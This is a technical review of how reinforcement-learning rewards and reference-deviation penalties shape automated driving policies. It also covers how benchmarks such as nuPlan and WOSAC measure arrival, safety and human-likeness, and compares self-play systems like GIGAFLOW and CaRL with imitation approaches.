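# Rewards that keep learned driving policies close to human or reference driving

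## Why a reward for safe arrival does not produce human driving

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. A formula called the *reward* scores the results of the program's actions, and training makes high-scoring actions more likely. In automated driving, the program is a *driving policy*, usually a neural network, that maps what the vehicle observes to its next steering and speed action. The obvious reward adds points for reaching the destination and subtracts points for crashing on the way. Policies trained on this reward can become very good at arriving but may not drive like people, because the reward includes nothing about how people drive. One remedy keeps the reward and adds a penalty for departing from a reference, which may be a recorded human drive, a model trained on such drives, or a conventional controller.

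Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, use about the simplest reward possible. Their simulated car receives +1 if it comes within two metres of its goal before time runs out, −1 if it hits something or crosses the edge of the road, and 0 otherwise. Ten times a second the policy takes in the car's own speed and size, the position of the goal, up to 31 nearby road users and the surrounding stretches of road, and it answers with a small movement forward, sideways and in heading. Training tries to maximise the expected value of the *discounted return*, the sum of all the rewards in a drive with later ones counting for less:

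$$G=\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}\,r_t$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $T$ is the last step, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1.

Policy-gradient methods raise this sum by comparing the result of an action with a second network's estimate for that situation. Training makes the action more probable in that situation if the result was better than the estimate, and less probable if it was worse. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than a set proportion in one update. That proportion is typically 10 or 20 per cent, according to *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025).

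### What the reward leaves open

A car that reaches its goal in reverse gets the same +1 as one that drives there normally. So does a car on the wrong side of the road, provided it meets nobody, because the penalty for leaving the road applies only at the road's edge, even if the car crosses the painted line. Cornelisse and colleagues name reversing, sideways travel and wrong-side driving as things a policy may well learn from this kind of reward, although the physics of their own simulator prevents sideways travel. A car that squeezes through a gap with ten centimetres to spare also incurs no penalty. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, point out that penalizing only collisions gives a drive full of close calls the same score as a cautious one.

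Discounting then breaks the tie between fast and slow arrival by favouring the faster one. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and ten steps a second, the settings of Cornelisse and colleagues, a reward loses half its value for every seven seconds of delay. Their policy trained on the reward alone finished its drives in 38 steps on average, against 64 for a policy also trained to stay close to human driving. At the start of the drive, a reward of 1 is worth 0.68 if it arrives at step 38 and 0.53 if it arrives at step 64. On these numbers, if the faster style sometimes ended in a crash at about the step when it would otherwise have arrived, it would still earn the higher expected return as long as it crashed in fewer than about 11 drives out of 100.

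That trade-off is an unintended side effect of discounting. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) explains that researchers discount because it helps deep reinforcement learning work, although the undiscounted sum is generally the correct statement of the goal for a task with a definite end. Setting $\gamma$ to 1 would not restore human pace either, because every arrival within the time limit would then be worth the same.

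### How the other vehicles move

What a policy learns also depends on the traffic it trains in. In *self-play*, copies of the policy drive all the vehicles in the simulation. The traffic improves as the policy does, and nobody has to write a model of other drivers. But the copies only need to coordinate with one another. A population that always drove on the left in a country where the rule is to drive on the right would collide no more often than one that followed the rule, and would earn the same return.

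In *log replay*, the learned policy drives among road users that repeat movements recorded in real traffic, for example in the nine-second scenes of the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. These movements are human, but they do not respond to the policy. If the policy brakes where the original driver did not, the recorded car behind may drive into it.

Simulated drivers that react by a fixed formula avoid this problem. The usual formula is the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), which Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing, in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*, used to reproduce traffic jams on German freeways. For a car at speed $v$, with a gap $s$ to the car ahead and a closing speed $\Delta v$, it sets the acceleration to

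$$\dot v=a\left[1-\left(\frac{v}{v_0}\right)^{4}-\left(\frac{s^*}{s}\right)^{2}\right],\qquad s^*=s_0+vT_h+\frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{ab}}$$

The first two terms in the bracket accelerate the car towards its desired speed $v_0$, with $a$ as the maximum acceleration. The last term brakes it when the gap falls short of the desired gap $s^*$. The desired gap combines a standstill distance $s_0$, a time headway of $T_h$ seconds, and an allowance for closing speed in which $b$ is a comfortable deceleration. When the car has ample room to stop for a stationary obstacle, it brakes more gently than a stop at constant deceleration would require, but in an emergency it brakes harder. Treiber and colleagues describe the model as collision-free, though this holds for a single lane of cars following one another. The formula contains no steering, so Cornelisse and colleagues have their IDM cars follow a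 precomputed lane centre.

### Writing the missing preferences by hand

If the bare reward omits lane discipline, courtesy and comfort, a designer can add a term for each. Cornelisse and colleagues count nine individually tuned reward terms in GIGAFLOW, a large self-play driving system from 2025. To assess such reward designs, Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving and examined ten in detail, mostly in correspondence with their authors.

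The simplest test of the ten reward functions compares two drives. One car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination, and the other stays parked. Anyone would choose the parked car. The returns could be calculated for nine of the ten functions, and seven of those nine give the crash the higher return, though one of the seven is for a racing video game, where the test is less fair. The original reward function of CARLA, a widely used open-source driving simulator, shows how this happens. It gives one point per metre of progress and subtracts 0.00002 points for total collision damage. On a one-kilometre route, the crashed car gets about 501 points, after a small deduction for leaving its lane, and the parked car gets none.

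The other two reward functions passed, so Knox and colleagues asked how much risk they tolerate. For each they solved

$$G(\text{parked})=p\,G(\text{success})+(1-p)\,G(\text{crash})$$

for $p$, the share of successful drives at which driving and staying parked are equally good. The strictest of the nine gives $p = 0.96$ on drives of 40 metres, or about one collision per kilometre. By their rough estimate this is 2,000 times the collision rate of a legally drunk American driver aged 16 or 17. The figures rest on assumed speeds and route lengths, but no plausible correction closes a gap of that size.

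One argument for lenient collision penalties is that a realistic penalty can prevent a policy from learning to drive. Early in training the policy drives badly, so not driving at all may earn more reward, and the policy may then never improve. Knox and colleagues accept that this happens, but answer that designers could start from a policy that already drives tolerably, or begin with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the policy improves. Designers can use human driving data to train the starting policy.

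*Reward shaping*, which rewards behaviour that usually accompanies good driving instead of the outcome itself, causes a different problem. Knox and colleagues found it in 13 of the 19 papers, with terms for staying near the lane centre, overtaking, and even steering straight at all times. A penalty for changing lanes discourages the car from moving over when a pedestrian behaves erratically at the kerb, even though that is the sensible response. According to its developers, the racing policy did not find the best line partly because the reward kept the car in the middle of the track.

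Missing terms are as common as bad ones. Three years later, Abouelazm and colleagues found several reward functions with no comfort term, so those rewards do not discourage harsh acceleration. They also describe progress terms that reward speed or distance travelled even when the car is heading away from its goal. The weights between terms usually have no principled basis. Eight research teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their reward, and all eight had adjusted it by trial and error until the trained policy looked satisfactory. A reward tuned this way may suit one algorithm in one set of scenes, but its effect elsewhere is unknown.

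### Copying human drivers instead

*Behavioural cloning* is supervised learning and uses no reward. For each recorded situation, training raises the probability that the policy assigns to the action the human took. The policy learns lane discipline and following distance without anyone having to specify them. The method's weakness appears in *closed loop*, when the policy's own actions determine the situations it meets next.

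Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the problem exactly. Let a cloned policy $\pi$ disagree with the expert $\pi^*$ with probability $\epsilon$ in situations taken from the expert's own drives. Let a drive last $T$ steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and let $J$ be the expected total cost. Then

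$$J(\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+T^2\epsilon$$

The square arises because one mistake can lead to many more. At each step the policy errs with probability of about $\epsilon$. An error can take the car somewhere the expert never went, which the training data don't cover, and the policy may then be wrong at every remaining step. Summing those remaining steps over every point at which the first mistake could happen gives a total that grows with $T^2$. The bound is tight, since on some problems the total does grow this fast.

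Suppose instead that the policy errs at rate $\epsilon$ in the situations its own driving produces. The bound becomes

$$J(\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+uT\epsilon$$

where $u$ is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert drives from then on. For a nine-second scene of 90 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, the first bound allows an extra cost of 8.1 and the second, with $u=1$, allows 0.09. How much this helps depends on the road. Where a competent driver could recover within a few steps, $u$ stays small. Where one wrong action spoils the rest of the drive, $u$ can grow in proportion to $T$ and the advantage disappears.

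The cloned models that Cornelisse and colleagues trained were better at predicting human actions than at driving. With 30 hours of human driving data, a model's predictions fell within five notches of the human action, on a finely divided scale, 94.9 per cent of the time. When the same model drove among replayed traffic, it reached its goal without colliding or leaving the road in only 67 per cent of scenes. With 30 minutes of data, the two figures were 87.3 and 37 per cent. Compounding in the strict sense may not explain the whole shortfall, because errors within the five-notch tolerance also add up over many steps.

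Ross and colleagues propose DAgger (dataset aggregation) as a fix. The learner drives, an expert gives the right action for each situation the learner reached, and the learner is retrained on all the data so far. This requires an expert who can respond to arbitrary situations, so recorded drives alone are not enough.

### Three kinds of reference and three points of entry

In reinforcement learning, the policy trains in closed loop from the start and learns from the consequences of its own mistakes, but it has no information about human driving habits. A penalty for departing from a reference supplies that information while the policy continues to train in closed loop.

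A *recorded drive* is the most direct reference. It gives one human's position at each moment in one scene, and a penalty can be based on the distance in metres between that position and the car's. The recording is no use once the car has good reason to be elsewhere. A *learned model of human driving*, often a cloned policy that the designer has frozen, gives probabilities for actions in any situation. Those probabilities may be poor in situations far from its training data, so the linear bound of Ross and colleagues, which assumes a competent expert, does not automatically apply. A *controller* also works in any situation, and its output is predictable, but it reflects an engineer's choices rather than a human driver's. IDM can provide the reference for speed. For steering, Delavari and colleagues describe a system in which a pure-pursuit controller, which aims the car at a point a little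 way ahead on its path, guides the learned policy.

Knox and colleagues object that shaping prescribes how to drive when the reward should measure what driving achieves, and the same objection can also be raised against all of these rewards. It is strongest when the reference is a controller or a planned path, since these are only means to an end. It can be partly answered when the reference is human driving, because other road users rely on shared conventions to predict what a car will do, so conformity on a public road is arguably one of the outcomes that matter. This supports keeping right and yielding as people do, but gives little support for copying one driver's position to the metre.

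The penalty can be part of the *reward*, where it counts towards the return and the policy learns to avoid actions that will lead to deviation later. It can also be added to the *training loss*, the quantity that each network update reduces. In that case, it compares the policy's action probabilities with the reference's in the situations the policy visits. Cornelisse and colleagues use their cloned models this way and leave the reward unchanged.

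The third way a reference can enter is through the *rule for ending an episode*. One reward function that Knox and colleagues examine, from Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2020), combines this rule with a reward term and uses a precomputed path as the reference. Every tenth of a second, the car can earn up to 1 point and loses 0.25 points for each metre between it and the path. If it is more than two metres away, the episode ends with a penalty of 1 point. The larger punishment is the loss of future rewards, which with a discount factor of 0.99 are worth up to 100 points to a car that would otherwise have kept driving perfectly. If the reward were negative at most steps, the same rule would instead encourage the car to leave the path, since that would end the losses.

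## How performance, safety and naturalness are measured

To test whether a reference helps, researchers run the trained policy in recorded scenes held out from training and compare it with a policy trained on the task reward alone. They measure whether the car reaches its destination, how often and how hard it crashes, and how closely its motion resembles a human driver's. A policy can do well on one of these measures and badly on the others, as when a car avoids driving into anything by staying parked. A policy that copies a careless driver can also score well on resemblance to humans while driving unsafely.

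### Arrival and progress

Cornelisse and colleagues measure *completion rate*, the share of cars that get within two metres of the goal in time, even if they hit something on the way. Their stricter measure, *score*, is 1 for a drive in which the car arrives without any collision or road-edge crossing, and 0 otherwise.

*Route progress* gives partial credit to a car that does not arrive. The calculation takes the point $x$ on the human's recorded path that lies nearest to the car's final position and asks how far along the path it is:

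$$\rho=\frac{d_x-d_p}{d_q-d_p}$$

Here $d_p$, $d_x$ and $d_q$ are the distances along the path to its start, to $x$ and to its end, respectively. Because measured progress depends only on the nearest point on the path, a car driving in the oncoming lane gets as much credit for progress as one in its own lane.

### The nuPlan closed-loop score

A broader test comes from Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues (2024), in *Towards learning-based planning*, who describe nuPlan, a benchmark with 1,282 hours of human driving from Boston, Pittsburgh, Las Vegas and Singapore. The policy drives a recorded scene in simulation, and its *closed-loop score* is a weighted average multiplied by several pass-or-fail terms:

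$$S=m_{\text{coll}}\,m_{\text{area}}\,m_{\text{prog}}\,m_{\text{dir}}\times\frac{5q_{\text{ttc}}+5q_{\text{prog}}+4q_{\text{speed}}+2q_{\text{comfort}}}{16}$$

The $q$ terms, each between 0 and 1, measure time to collision (how long until two road users would touch if both kept their current speed and direction), progress relative to the human driver, compliance with the speed limit, and comfort. The multipliers $m$ cover at-fault collisions, staying in the drivable area, making minimum progress and driving in the right direction. According to *Asynchronous Large Language Model Enhanced Planner for Autonomous Driving* (2024), hitting a static object such as a traffic cone halves the score, and any other at-fault collision reduces it to zero. The score is also zero unless the car makes more than a fifth of the human driver's progress.

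A car that scores zero on comfort but is otherwise perfect still gets 14/16, or 0.875. A car that drives faster than the human driver loses nothing as long as it obeys the speed limit, because the progress term is capped at 1. A high nuPlan score is therefore good evidence of safe, lawful progress but weak evidence of natural driving.

The average over scenes also does not show how failures are distributed. A policy can average 0.80 by scoring 0.80 on every scene, or by scoring 1 on four out of five scenes and 0 on the fifth. *nuPlan-R* (2025) distinguishes these cases by adding a *success rate*, the share of scenes with a score above zero.

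NuPlan runs each scene in two modes. The *non-reactive* mode is log replay. In the *reactive* mode, the other vehicles follow IDM, while pedestrians and cyclists repeat their recorded movements. The mode can affect a planner's score considerably. *CaRL* (2025) reports that Diffusion Planner, which is trained by imitation, scores 90 out of 100 in non-reactive traffic and 83 in reactive traffic. *LHPF* (2024) treats the reactive score as the main result, on the grounds that reactive traffic is closer to real conditions.

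However, reactive traffic has its own bias. Karnchanachari and colleagues warn that a planner that uses IDM may gain an unfair advantage when the cars around it also use IDM. Their IDM planner beat their imitation-trained planner by 0.76 to 0.67 in the reactive mode. It also won by 0.73 to 0.68 in the non-reactive mode, so its lead cannot come entirely from sharing a formula with the traffic. A learned policy trained to stay close to an IDM controller may gain the same unfair advantage.

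Montali, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge*, observe that replayed cars look far more aggressive than real drivers, because they never give way, and that IDM cars are too accommodating. A result that holds with both kinds of traffic is therefore more convincing than a result with either alone.

Planners can also be tested in learned traffic. In *SPACER*, Chang, Rangesh and colleagues (2025) scored several dozen planners among replayed cars, cars driven by an imitation model, and cars driven by their own self-play policy. Scores among the self-play cars agreed less with the replay scores than scores among the imitation-driven cars did. Chang and colleagues take this as a sign that their cars react more realistically. That may be right, but traffic that was unrealistic in some new way would also lower the agreement.

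### Collisions and their severity

Cornelisse and colleagues define the *collision rate* as the share of drives in which the car collides with another vehicle at least once. In nine-second scenes, a rate of 1 per cent means about one collision for every 15 minutes of driving. Some of those collisions happen only because replayed traffic cannot respond to the car, so the rate is not an estimate of what would happen on a road.

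The *at-fault collision rate* is meant to exclude such cases. Cornelisse and colleagues take their rule from NAVSIM, another driving benchmark. A collision is the tested car's fault if the other vehicle is in front of it at impact and the tested car is moving towards that vehicle, so being hit from behind does not count.

The rule can err in either direction. Cornelisse and colleagues point out that some replayed cars cut in so abruptly that the tested car has almost no physically possible way to avoid them. The collision still counts against the tested car. But a car that brakes hard for no reason and gets hit from behind is not blamed. Hesitant driving can thus cause collisions that appear only in the plain collision rate, so a fair comparison needs both that rate and the at-fault rate.

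The choice of scenes matters as much as the rule. In many Waymo recordings, the test car never has to yield to or coordinate with anyone. Cornelisse and colleagues ranked 10,000 scenes by how often the test car's recorded path crosses the paths of others, and kept the top 200 as a harder test. Their best policies have an at-fault rate three to four times as high in those 200 scenes.

The *off-road rate* is the share of drives in which the car's outline crosses the edge of the road. Neither this rate nor the off-road penalty in the bare reward covers driving in the oncoming lane, but nuPlan's direction multiplier does.

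Counting collisions treats a parking-lot tap and a high-speed crash alike. Cornelisse and colleagues therefore also estimate *collision severity* as the sudden change in the tested car's velocity at impact. For car $i$ hitting road user $j$,

$$\Delta v_i=\frac{m_j}{m_i+m_j}\,(1+e)\,\max\{0,\;(\vec v_i-\vec v_j)\cdot\hat n\}$$

where $m_i$ and $m_j$ are the masses, $\hat n$ is a vector of length 1 pointing from the centre of $i$ to the centre of $j$, and $e=0.1$ allows for a slight rebound. The last factor is the speed at which the two are closing. (Cornelisse and colleagues print the two velocities in the opposite order, but with $\hat n$ pointing this way that would give zero for every real impact.) They estimate a vehicle's mass from its length and width, with 1,500 kg for an ordinary saloon, and assume 75 kg for a pedestrian.

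If a saloon at 10 m/s hits an identical stationary one, its velocity changes by $\tfrac12\times1.1\times10=5.5$ m/s. The risk of serious injury rises substantially when the change exceeds 15 miles per hour (6.7 m/s). If the same car hits a standing pedestrian at the same speed, its velocity changes by only 0.52 m/s, barely above the 1 mile per hour at which Waymo starts to report collisions, while the pedestrian's changes by about 10.5 m/s. The tested car's velocity change is therefore a reasonable guide to the danger to its occupants, but almost no guide to the danger to pedestrians.

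The average $\Delta v$ per collision can also mislead. If a policy learned to avoid only minor bumps, it would be safer, but its average would rise. The number of severe collisions per thousand drives does not have this problem.

### Distance from a recorded drive

The simplest measure of naturalness is how far the car is from where the human was. *Average displacement error* (ADE) is the mean over the drive of

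$$\lVert p_t-q_t\rVert$$

where $p_t$ is the car's position at time $t$ and $q_t$ is the human's position at the same time. Cornelisse and colleagues also split the error in two. The *lateral* part is the distance from the car to the nearest point of the human's path, at whatever time the human was there. The *longitudinal* part is how far that nearest point lies ahead of or behind the human's position at time $t$, measured along the path.

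Displacement error is worth reporting as separate longitudinal and lateral errors, because the total can rate a car in the wrong lane as closer to human driving than a car that is only ahead of schedule. Suppose a human drives along a straight road at a steady 10 m/s, and the policy follows the same path at the same speed but two seconds early. Its displacement error is 20 m throughout, all of it longitudinal. A car that matches the human's timing but drives 3.5 m to one side, in the oncoming lane, has a displacement error of only 3.5 m, all of it lateral.

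A deeper problem is that the recording shows only one of several acceptable drives. Another competent driver might have waited instead of taking the same gap. Montali and colleagues give this as their reason for not ranking entries by displacement error, and their results support this choice. The most realistic entry in their 2023 competition was on average 3.9 m from the recording, while a lower-ranked entry was only 2.1 m away. A common remedy is to simulate each scene many times and keep the smallest error (*minADE*), so that a policy needs to come close to the recording only once.

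In nuPlan too, a planner can predict human driving well and still drive worse than one that predicts it poorly. The benchmark's *open-loop* score compares a planner's proposed path with the human's while the car follows the recorded drive. In tests by Karnchanachari and colleagues, the imitation-trained planner scored 0.90 on this measure and the IDM planner 0.30. But IDM had the better closed-loop scores, given above, for which the planners controlled the car.

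Evaluation can also be circular when the reward uses recorded drives. A policy rewarded for staying near human positions will have a lower displacement error almost by definition. Testing on unseen recordings can show that the policy generalizes, but not that staying near human positions was the right goal. An improvement in something training did not target, such as at-fault collisions when driving among IDM cars, is better evidence.

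### The WOSAC realism score

The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge (WOSAC) compares the statistics of simulated and recorded motion. An entrant's model receives 1.1 seconds of a recorded scene and simulates the next eight seconds 32 times, for up to 128 road users. The evaluation then computes nine features for each of them:

- *kinematic*: speed, acceleration, turning speed and turning acceleration;
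- *interactive*: distance to the nearest object, collisions and time to collision;
- *map*: distance to the road edge and leaving the road.

For each feature, the 32 simulations yield a histogram of values. The histogram assigns a probability $p$ to the value $F(x^*_t)$ that the feature takes in the recording at time $t$. Averaging over the $N$ time steps with valid data gives

$$m=\exp\left(\frac1N\sum_t\log p\big(F(x^*_t)\big)\right)$$

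which is high if the recorded behaviour was common in the simulations. The *realism score* is a weighted average of the nine values of $m$ over all scenes. In the 2023 version, collisions and leaving the road each count twice as much as any other feature. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) also describes a heavier weight for collisions.

The evaluation ignores when a value occurs within the eight seconds. A car that drove the human's path two seconds early would therefore lose no points for speed, though its distances to other cars might differ. Ignoring timing also keeps a perfect copy from scoring 1, because a car pulling away from a light has many different speeds in one scene and each speed gets only part of the probability. Montali and colleagues entered 32 copies of the original recordings, which scored 0.722. Cars that kept their last speed and heading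 scored 0.287, and the best entrant scored 0.645.

Those figures cannot be compared with scores from later years. Chang and colleagues report 0.766 for an imitation model, higher than the recordings themselves scored in 2023, so the scoring method must have changed. They also tested only vehicles, on 2 per cent of the validation scenes, so comparisons are safest within a single paper. On the 2024 version, *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025) reports 0.653 for SUMO, a traffic simulator whose cars follow hand-written rules. Recent scores therefore run roughly from 0.65 for rule-based cars to 0.77 for the best imitation models, and a gain of 0.03 is not trivial.

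A high realism score also requires variety. Montali and colleagues found that one model scored 11 per cent higher when it sampled 32 different futures than when it repeated its most likely future 32 times. A policy that always takes its best action can therefore score poorly even if each of its drives would look natural to a passenger.

Chang and colleagues show more serious faults. In one scene, the recorded car turned into a parking lot, while their policy drove straight and stayed on the road. The policy still got a low map score because the recorded turn was rare in its simulations. In another scene, sensor noise made two recorded cars appear to collide, so policies got low scores for avoiding the collision. Similarly, if a recorded car clips the road edge, a policy that stays on the road gets a score near zero.

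Matching human statistics does not show that a policy is safe, even when the recordings are clean. People have close calls and crashes, and Montali and colleagues note that a model that removes every collision is, strictly speaking, less realistic. Reproducing human collisions is desirable in simulated traffic meant to test other vehicles, but not in a car that carries passengers. In the comparison by Cornelisse and colleagues, the model with the highest realism score collided more often and finished fewer drives than the policies trained by self-play with a human reference.

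The circularity described above also applies here, though less strongly. Cornelisse et al. and Chang et al. both derive their reference models from Waymo recordings, and WOSAC tests policies against other recordings from the same dataset. A higher realism score therefore shows that the reference has shaped the policy, but not that people elsewhere would find its driving natural.

### Judgements by people

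A more direct test would be to have passengers or other observers rate drives by policies trained with and without a reference, without telling them which was which. Neither Cornelisse and colleagues nor Chang and colleagues base their comparison on such ratings. Cornelisse and colleagues did study videos of their own policies, and they describe those trained with a human reference as more considerate, saying they keep longer following distances, avoid cutting in and yield at intersections. Readers can check following distance and yielding in the published videos, but the developers' own interpretation of selected videos is weaker evidence than blind ratings, and it cannot show how a ride feels from inside the car.

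## What pure reinforcement learning achieves on the road

A human reference is worth adding only if it supplies something that a better reward and more varied training cannot. The strongest evidence that it may be unnecessary comes from GIGAFLOW, a simulator and training system developed at Apple. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes a policy that was trained without any recorded human driving and beat the best earlier systems on three public benchmarks.

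This driving, like all the driving discussed below, took place in simulation. The policies also received the positions of other vehicles directly instead of having to find them in camera images. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) reports that all earlier self-play results in driving relied on such inputs.

### GIGAFLOW's reward and its traffic

GIGAFLOW runs 38,400 simulated worlds at once on a single machine with eight graphics processors. Each world holds up to 150 road users, from pedestrians to trucks, all controlled by one neural network. In under ten days, these road users cover 1.6 billion km, or 9,500 years of driving. At the stated cost of under $5 per million kilometres, the whole run costs less than $8,000. Road users start at random points on distorted copies of eight synthetic maps and head for random goals, which produces merges, traffic jams and blocked junctions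 without any scripting.

The reward has nine terms. They cover reaching goals, collisions, leaving the road, comfort, position in the lane, forward speed, reversing, crossing the stop line at a red light, and time. Each goal or intermediate waypoint earns 1 point. The collision term is

$$R_{\text{collision}}=-(\alpha_c+0.1\,|v|)$$

where $v$ is the car's speed in metres per second and $\alpha_c$ is a weight that the system draws at random between 0 and 3 for each car in each episode. At 10 m/s, a crash therefore costs one car 1 point and another 4. The weights for lane direction vary far more. At the strictest setting, about four seconds of driving the wrong way at 10 m/s cancel the reward for a goal. At the most lenient, it would take more than an hour.

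The network receives its own car's reward weights as an input, so it learns a range of driving styles, and engineers can choose one afterwards by setting the weights. Training includes both careful and reckless drivers, but the network never receives other cars' weights, so it cannot tell in advance which drivers are which. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues also make up to 5 per cent of drivers occasionally fail to see other vehicles and up to 10 per cent brake sharply at random moments.

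The vehicle model rules out some unnatural driving by preventing a simulated car from braking harder than 5 m/s² or accelerating sideways at more than 4 m/s². Within those limits, the comfort term penalises acceleration above 3 m/s² and *jerk*, the rate at which acceleration changes, above 5 m/s³. GIGAFLOW discounts future rewards more slowly than the system of Cornelisse and colleagues, so a reward loses half its value in about three and a half minutes instead of seven seconds. Even so, traffic lights in training stay red for at most ten seconds, because a policy that discounts future rewards could gain by running the light during a longer wait.

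### How well GIGAFLOW drives, and how humanly

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues ran the same policy on all three benchmarks without further training. On Val14, a standard set of 1,118 nuPlan scenes, it scored 93.8 in reactive traffic, compared with 92.2 for the best earlier planner. On Longest6, a set of long routes in CARLA, its driving score (route completion reduced for each infraction) was 92, compared with 83 for a hand-written expert driver.

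The third benchmark, Waymax, starts from Waymo recordings and uses IDM to control the other cars. The policy collided in 0.43 per cent of scenes, compared with 4.59 per cent for a behaviourally cloned policy. These figures are only loosely comparable, because Cusumano-Towner and colleagues fixed faults in the IDM traffic before running their own policy and took the cloned policy's figure from an earlier paper.

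The developers also watched every collision. They blame their policy for five of the 187 in Waymax and none of the 15 in nuPlan. These judgments are their own, but they published the videos.

A separate test filled the simulated roads with cautious copies of the policy, which drove more than 3 million km between incidents on average. American drivers average about 829,000 km per police-reported crash. The result is impressive evidence of stable simulated traffic, but it doesn't show how the policy would fare among human drivers, because every other car in the test drove the same way.

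The results are weaker on naturalness. In Waymax, the reinforcement learning policy was on average 5.9 m from where the human had been, compared with 2.3 m for the cloned policy. GIGAFLOW reached 0.62 on the 2023 version of the WOSAC realism score. Parked cars score 0.50, the best entrant in the comparison 0.66, and the recordings of real traffic 0.72. GIGAFLOW's score is therefore a little over halfway between those of parked cars and real traffic.

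The policy's collision score is high, but no higher than that of the parked cars. Its speed score is 0.26, compared with more than 0.4 for the leading imitation models. Adding tiny random errors to every position, to mimic sensor noise, raised the total score by about 0.02, so part of the total is unrelated to driving. These results suggest that the policy avoids collisions, stays on the road and moves smoothly, but chooses different speeds from people. That description is fairer than "naturalistic", the term Cusumano-Towner and colleagues use.

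### CaRL and the case for a simple reward

CaRL, a system from the University of Tübingen, replaces most of this reward design with one quantity. At each step the policy receives

$$r_t=RC_t\prod_i p_{t,i}-T$$

where $RC_t$ is the percentage of the route completed during that step. Each factor $p_{t,i}$ equals 1 unless the car is breaking a soft rule such as the speed limit, in which case it is smaller. A collision or other major infraction ends the episode. The final deduction $T$ is 1 for collisions and red-light violations and 0 otherwise. A perfect drive earns 100 points, and the main cost of a crash is the part of the route that the car can no longer complete.

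This reward fails the simplest test that Knox and colleagues proposed. Without discounting, a car that crashes halfway earns about 49 points, while a parked car earns none. The deduction for crashing is small so that an untrained policy still sets off. The highest possible return requires finishing without an infraction, but setting off would earn more than staying parked even if every drive ended in a crash.

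*CaRL*'s simple reward has an advantage when training is scaled up. PPO divides the collected driving into *mini-batches* and updates the network once for each. Large mini-batches let many processors share the work. *CaRL* compares its reward with that of Roach, an earlier CARLA system whose reward includes separate terms for matching the speed, position and heading set by a rule-based planner. When the mini-batch grew from 256 to 1,024 steps, the driving score with Roach's reward fell from 34 to 2, while the score with the simple reward rose from 21 to 38.

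With Roach's reward and large mini-batches, the policy got stuck standing still on many routes. Roach's reward adds its terms together, so a stationary car can still score well for position and heading. A proposed but unconfirmed explanation for why the policy stayed stuck is that averaging over more steps smooths out the random variation that would otherwise help it escape. In CaRL's reward, a car that makes no progress earns nothing, however well it is positioned. Roach's reward also led some policies to wait at green lights, because they could then earn a steady reward for standing correctly at the next red one.

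Training on 300 million steps instead of 10 million, with larger mini-batches, raised CaRL's score from 31 to 64. Two earlier reinforcement-learning systems, retrained for the same test, scored 22 and 7. A rule-based driver scored 73, helped by advance information about which hazard was coming. These scores come from a newer version of Longest6 with much faster traffic, so they cannot be compared with GIGAFLOW's 92.

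Val14 allows a closer comparison. The GIGAFLOW figure below comes from Cusumano-Towner and colleagues, and the rest come from *CaRL*. PDM-Closed extends IDM by simulating several candidate paths and choosing the best.

| Planner | Basis | Non-reactive | Reactive |
|---|---|---|---|
| GIGAFLOW | reward only | – | 93.8 |
| CaRL | reward only | 91.3 | 90.6 |
| PDM-Closed | hand-written rules | 92.8 | 92.1 |
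| Diffusion Planner | imitation | 89.6 | 82.7 |
| Recorded human drive | replay | 93.5 | 80.3 |

CaRL's score drops by less than a point when the other traffic is reactive, far less than Diffusion Planner's. The human recording drops by thirteen points, to 80.3, because the IDM cars no longer do what the human driver was responding to. A higher score in reactive traffic therefore doesn't prove that a planner drives better than a human. The results also don't show that this benchmark requires learning, since the rule-based PDM-Closed beats CaRL in both modes.

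### What takes the place of human data

Both systems rely on engineers to supply conventions through the reward, variety through randomisation, and some smoothness through limits on acceleration. GIGAFLOW reads the direction of each lane from the map, so one policy can handle both right-hand traffic in Boston and left-hand traffic in Singapore.

Comfort limits are harder to set without human reference data. CaRL reports finding no such values for CARLA's vehicle physics, so it sets wide bounds and acknowledges that the resulting driving might be uncomfortable in a real car.

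Qiu, Saviolo and colleagues (2026) aim to make this approach more realistic in *Heterogeneous Self-Play for Realistic Highway Traffic Simulation*. Their system, PHASE, trains one policy for cars and articulated lorries on synthetic highway scenes. Each vehicle receives a goal, a target speed, its type and dimensions, and a number that scales how strongly it can change its acceleration.

The reward has eight terms, and the weights of some change during training. The reward for progress fades to zero, while the penalties for collisions and leaving the road grow to 2.69 times their initial size. Only the vehicle at fault receives a penalty for a collision. An episode ends for any vehicle whose goal is behind it, which prevents wild last-moment lane changes.

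PHASE also includes a deviation penalty, though its reference is not a driver. The training objective subtracts

$$\lambda_{\text{KL}}\,D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\mathcal N(0,\Sigma_0)\big)$$

The KL divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how much one probability distribution over actions differs from another, and $\lambda_{\text{KL}}$ is the penalty weight. The penalty grows as the policy's distribution in situation $s$ differs more from a bell curve centred on zero jerk and zero steering movement. This discourages abrupt control without using human data.

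On 512 ten-second scenes from exiD, a set of German highway recordings, 96.3 per cent of vehicles reached their goals without causing a collision, and the mean displacement error over five seconds was 2.4 m. The comparison method, from *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025), was trained on the same synthetic scenes but had been designed for urban traffic. Its results were 26.6 per cent and 6.6 m.

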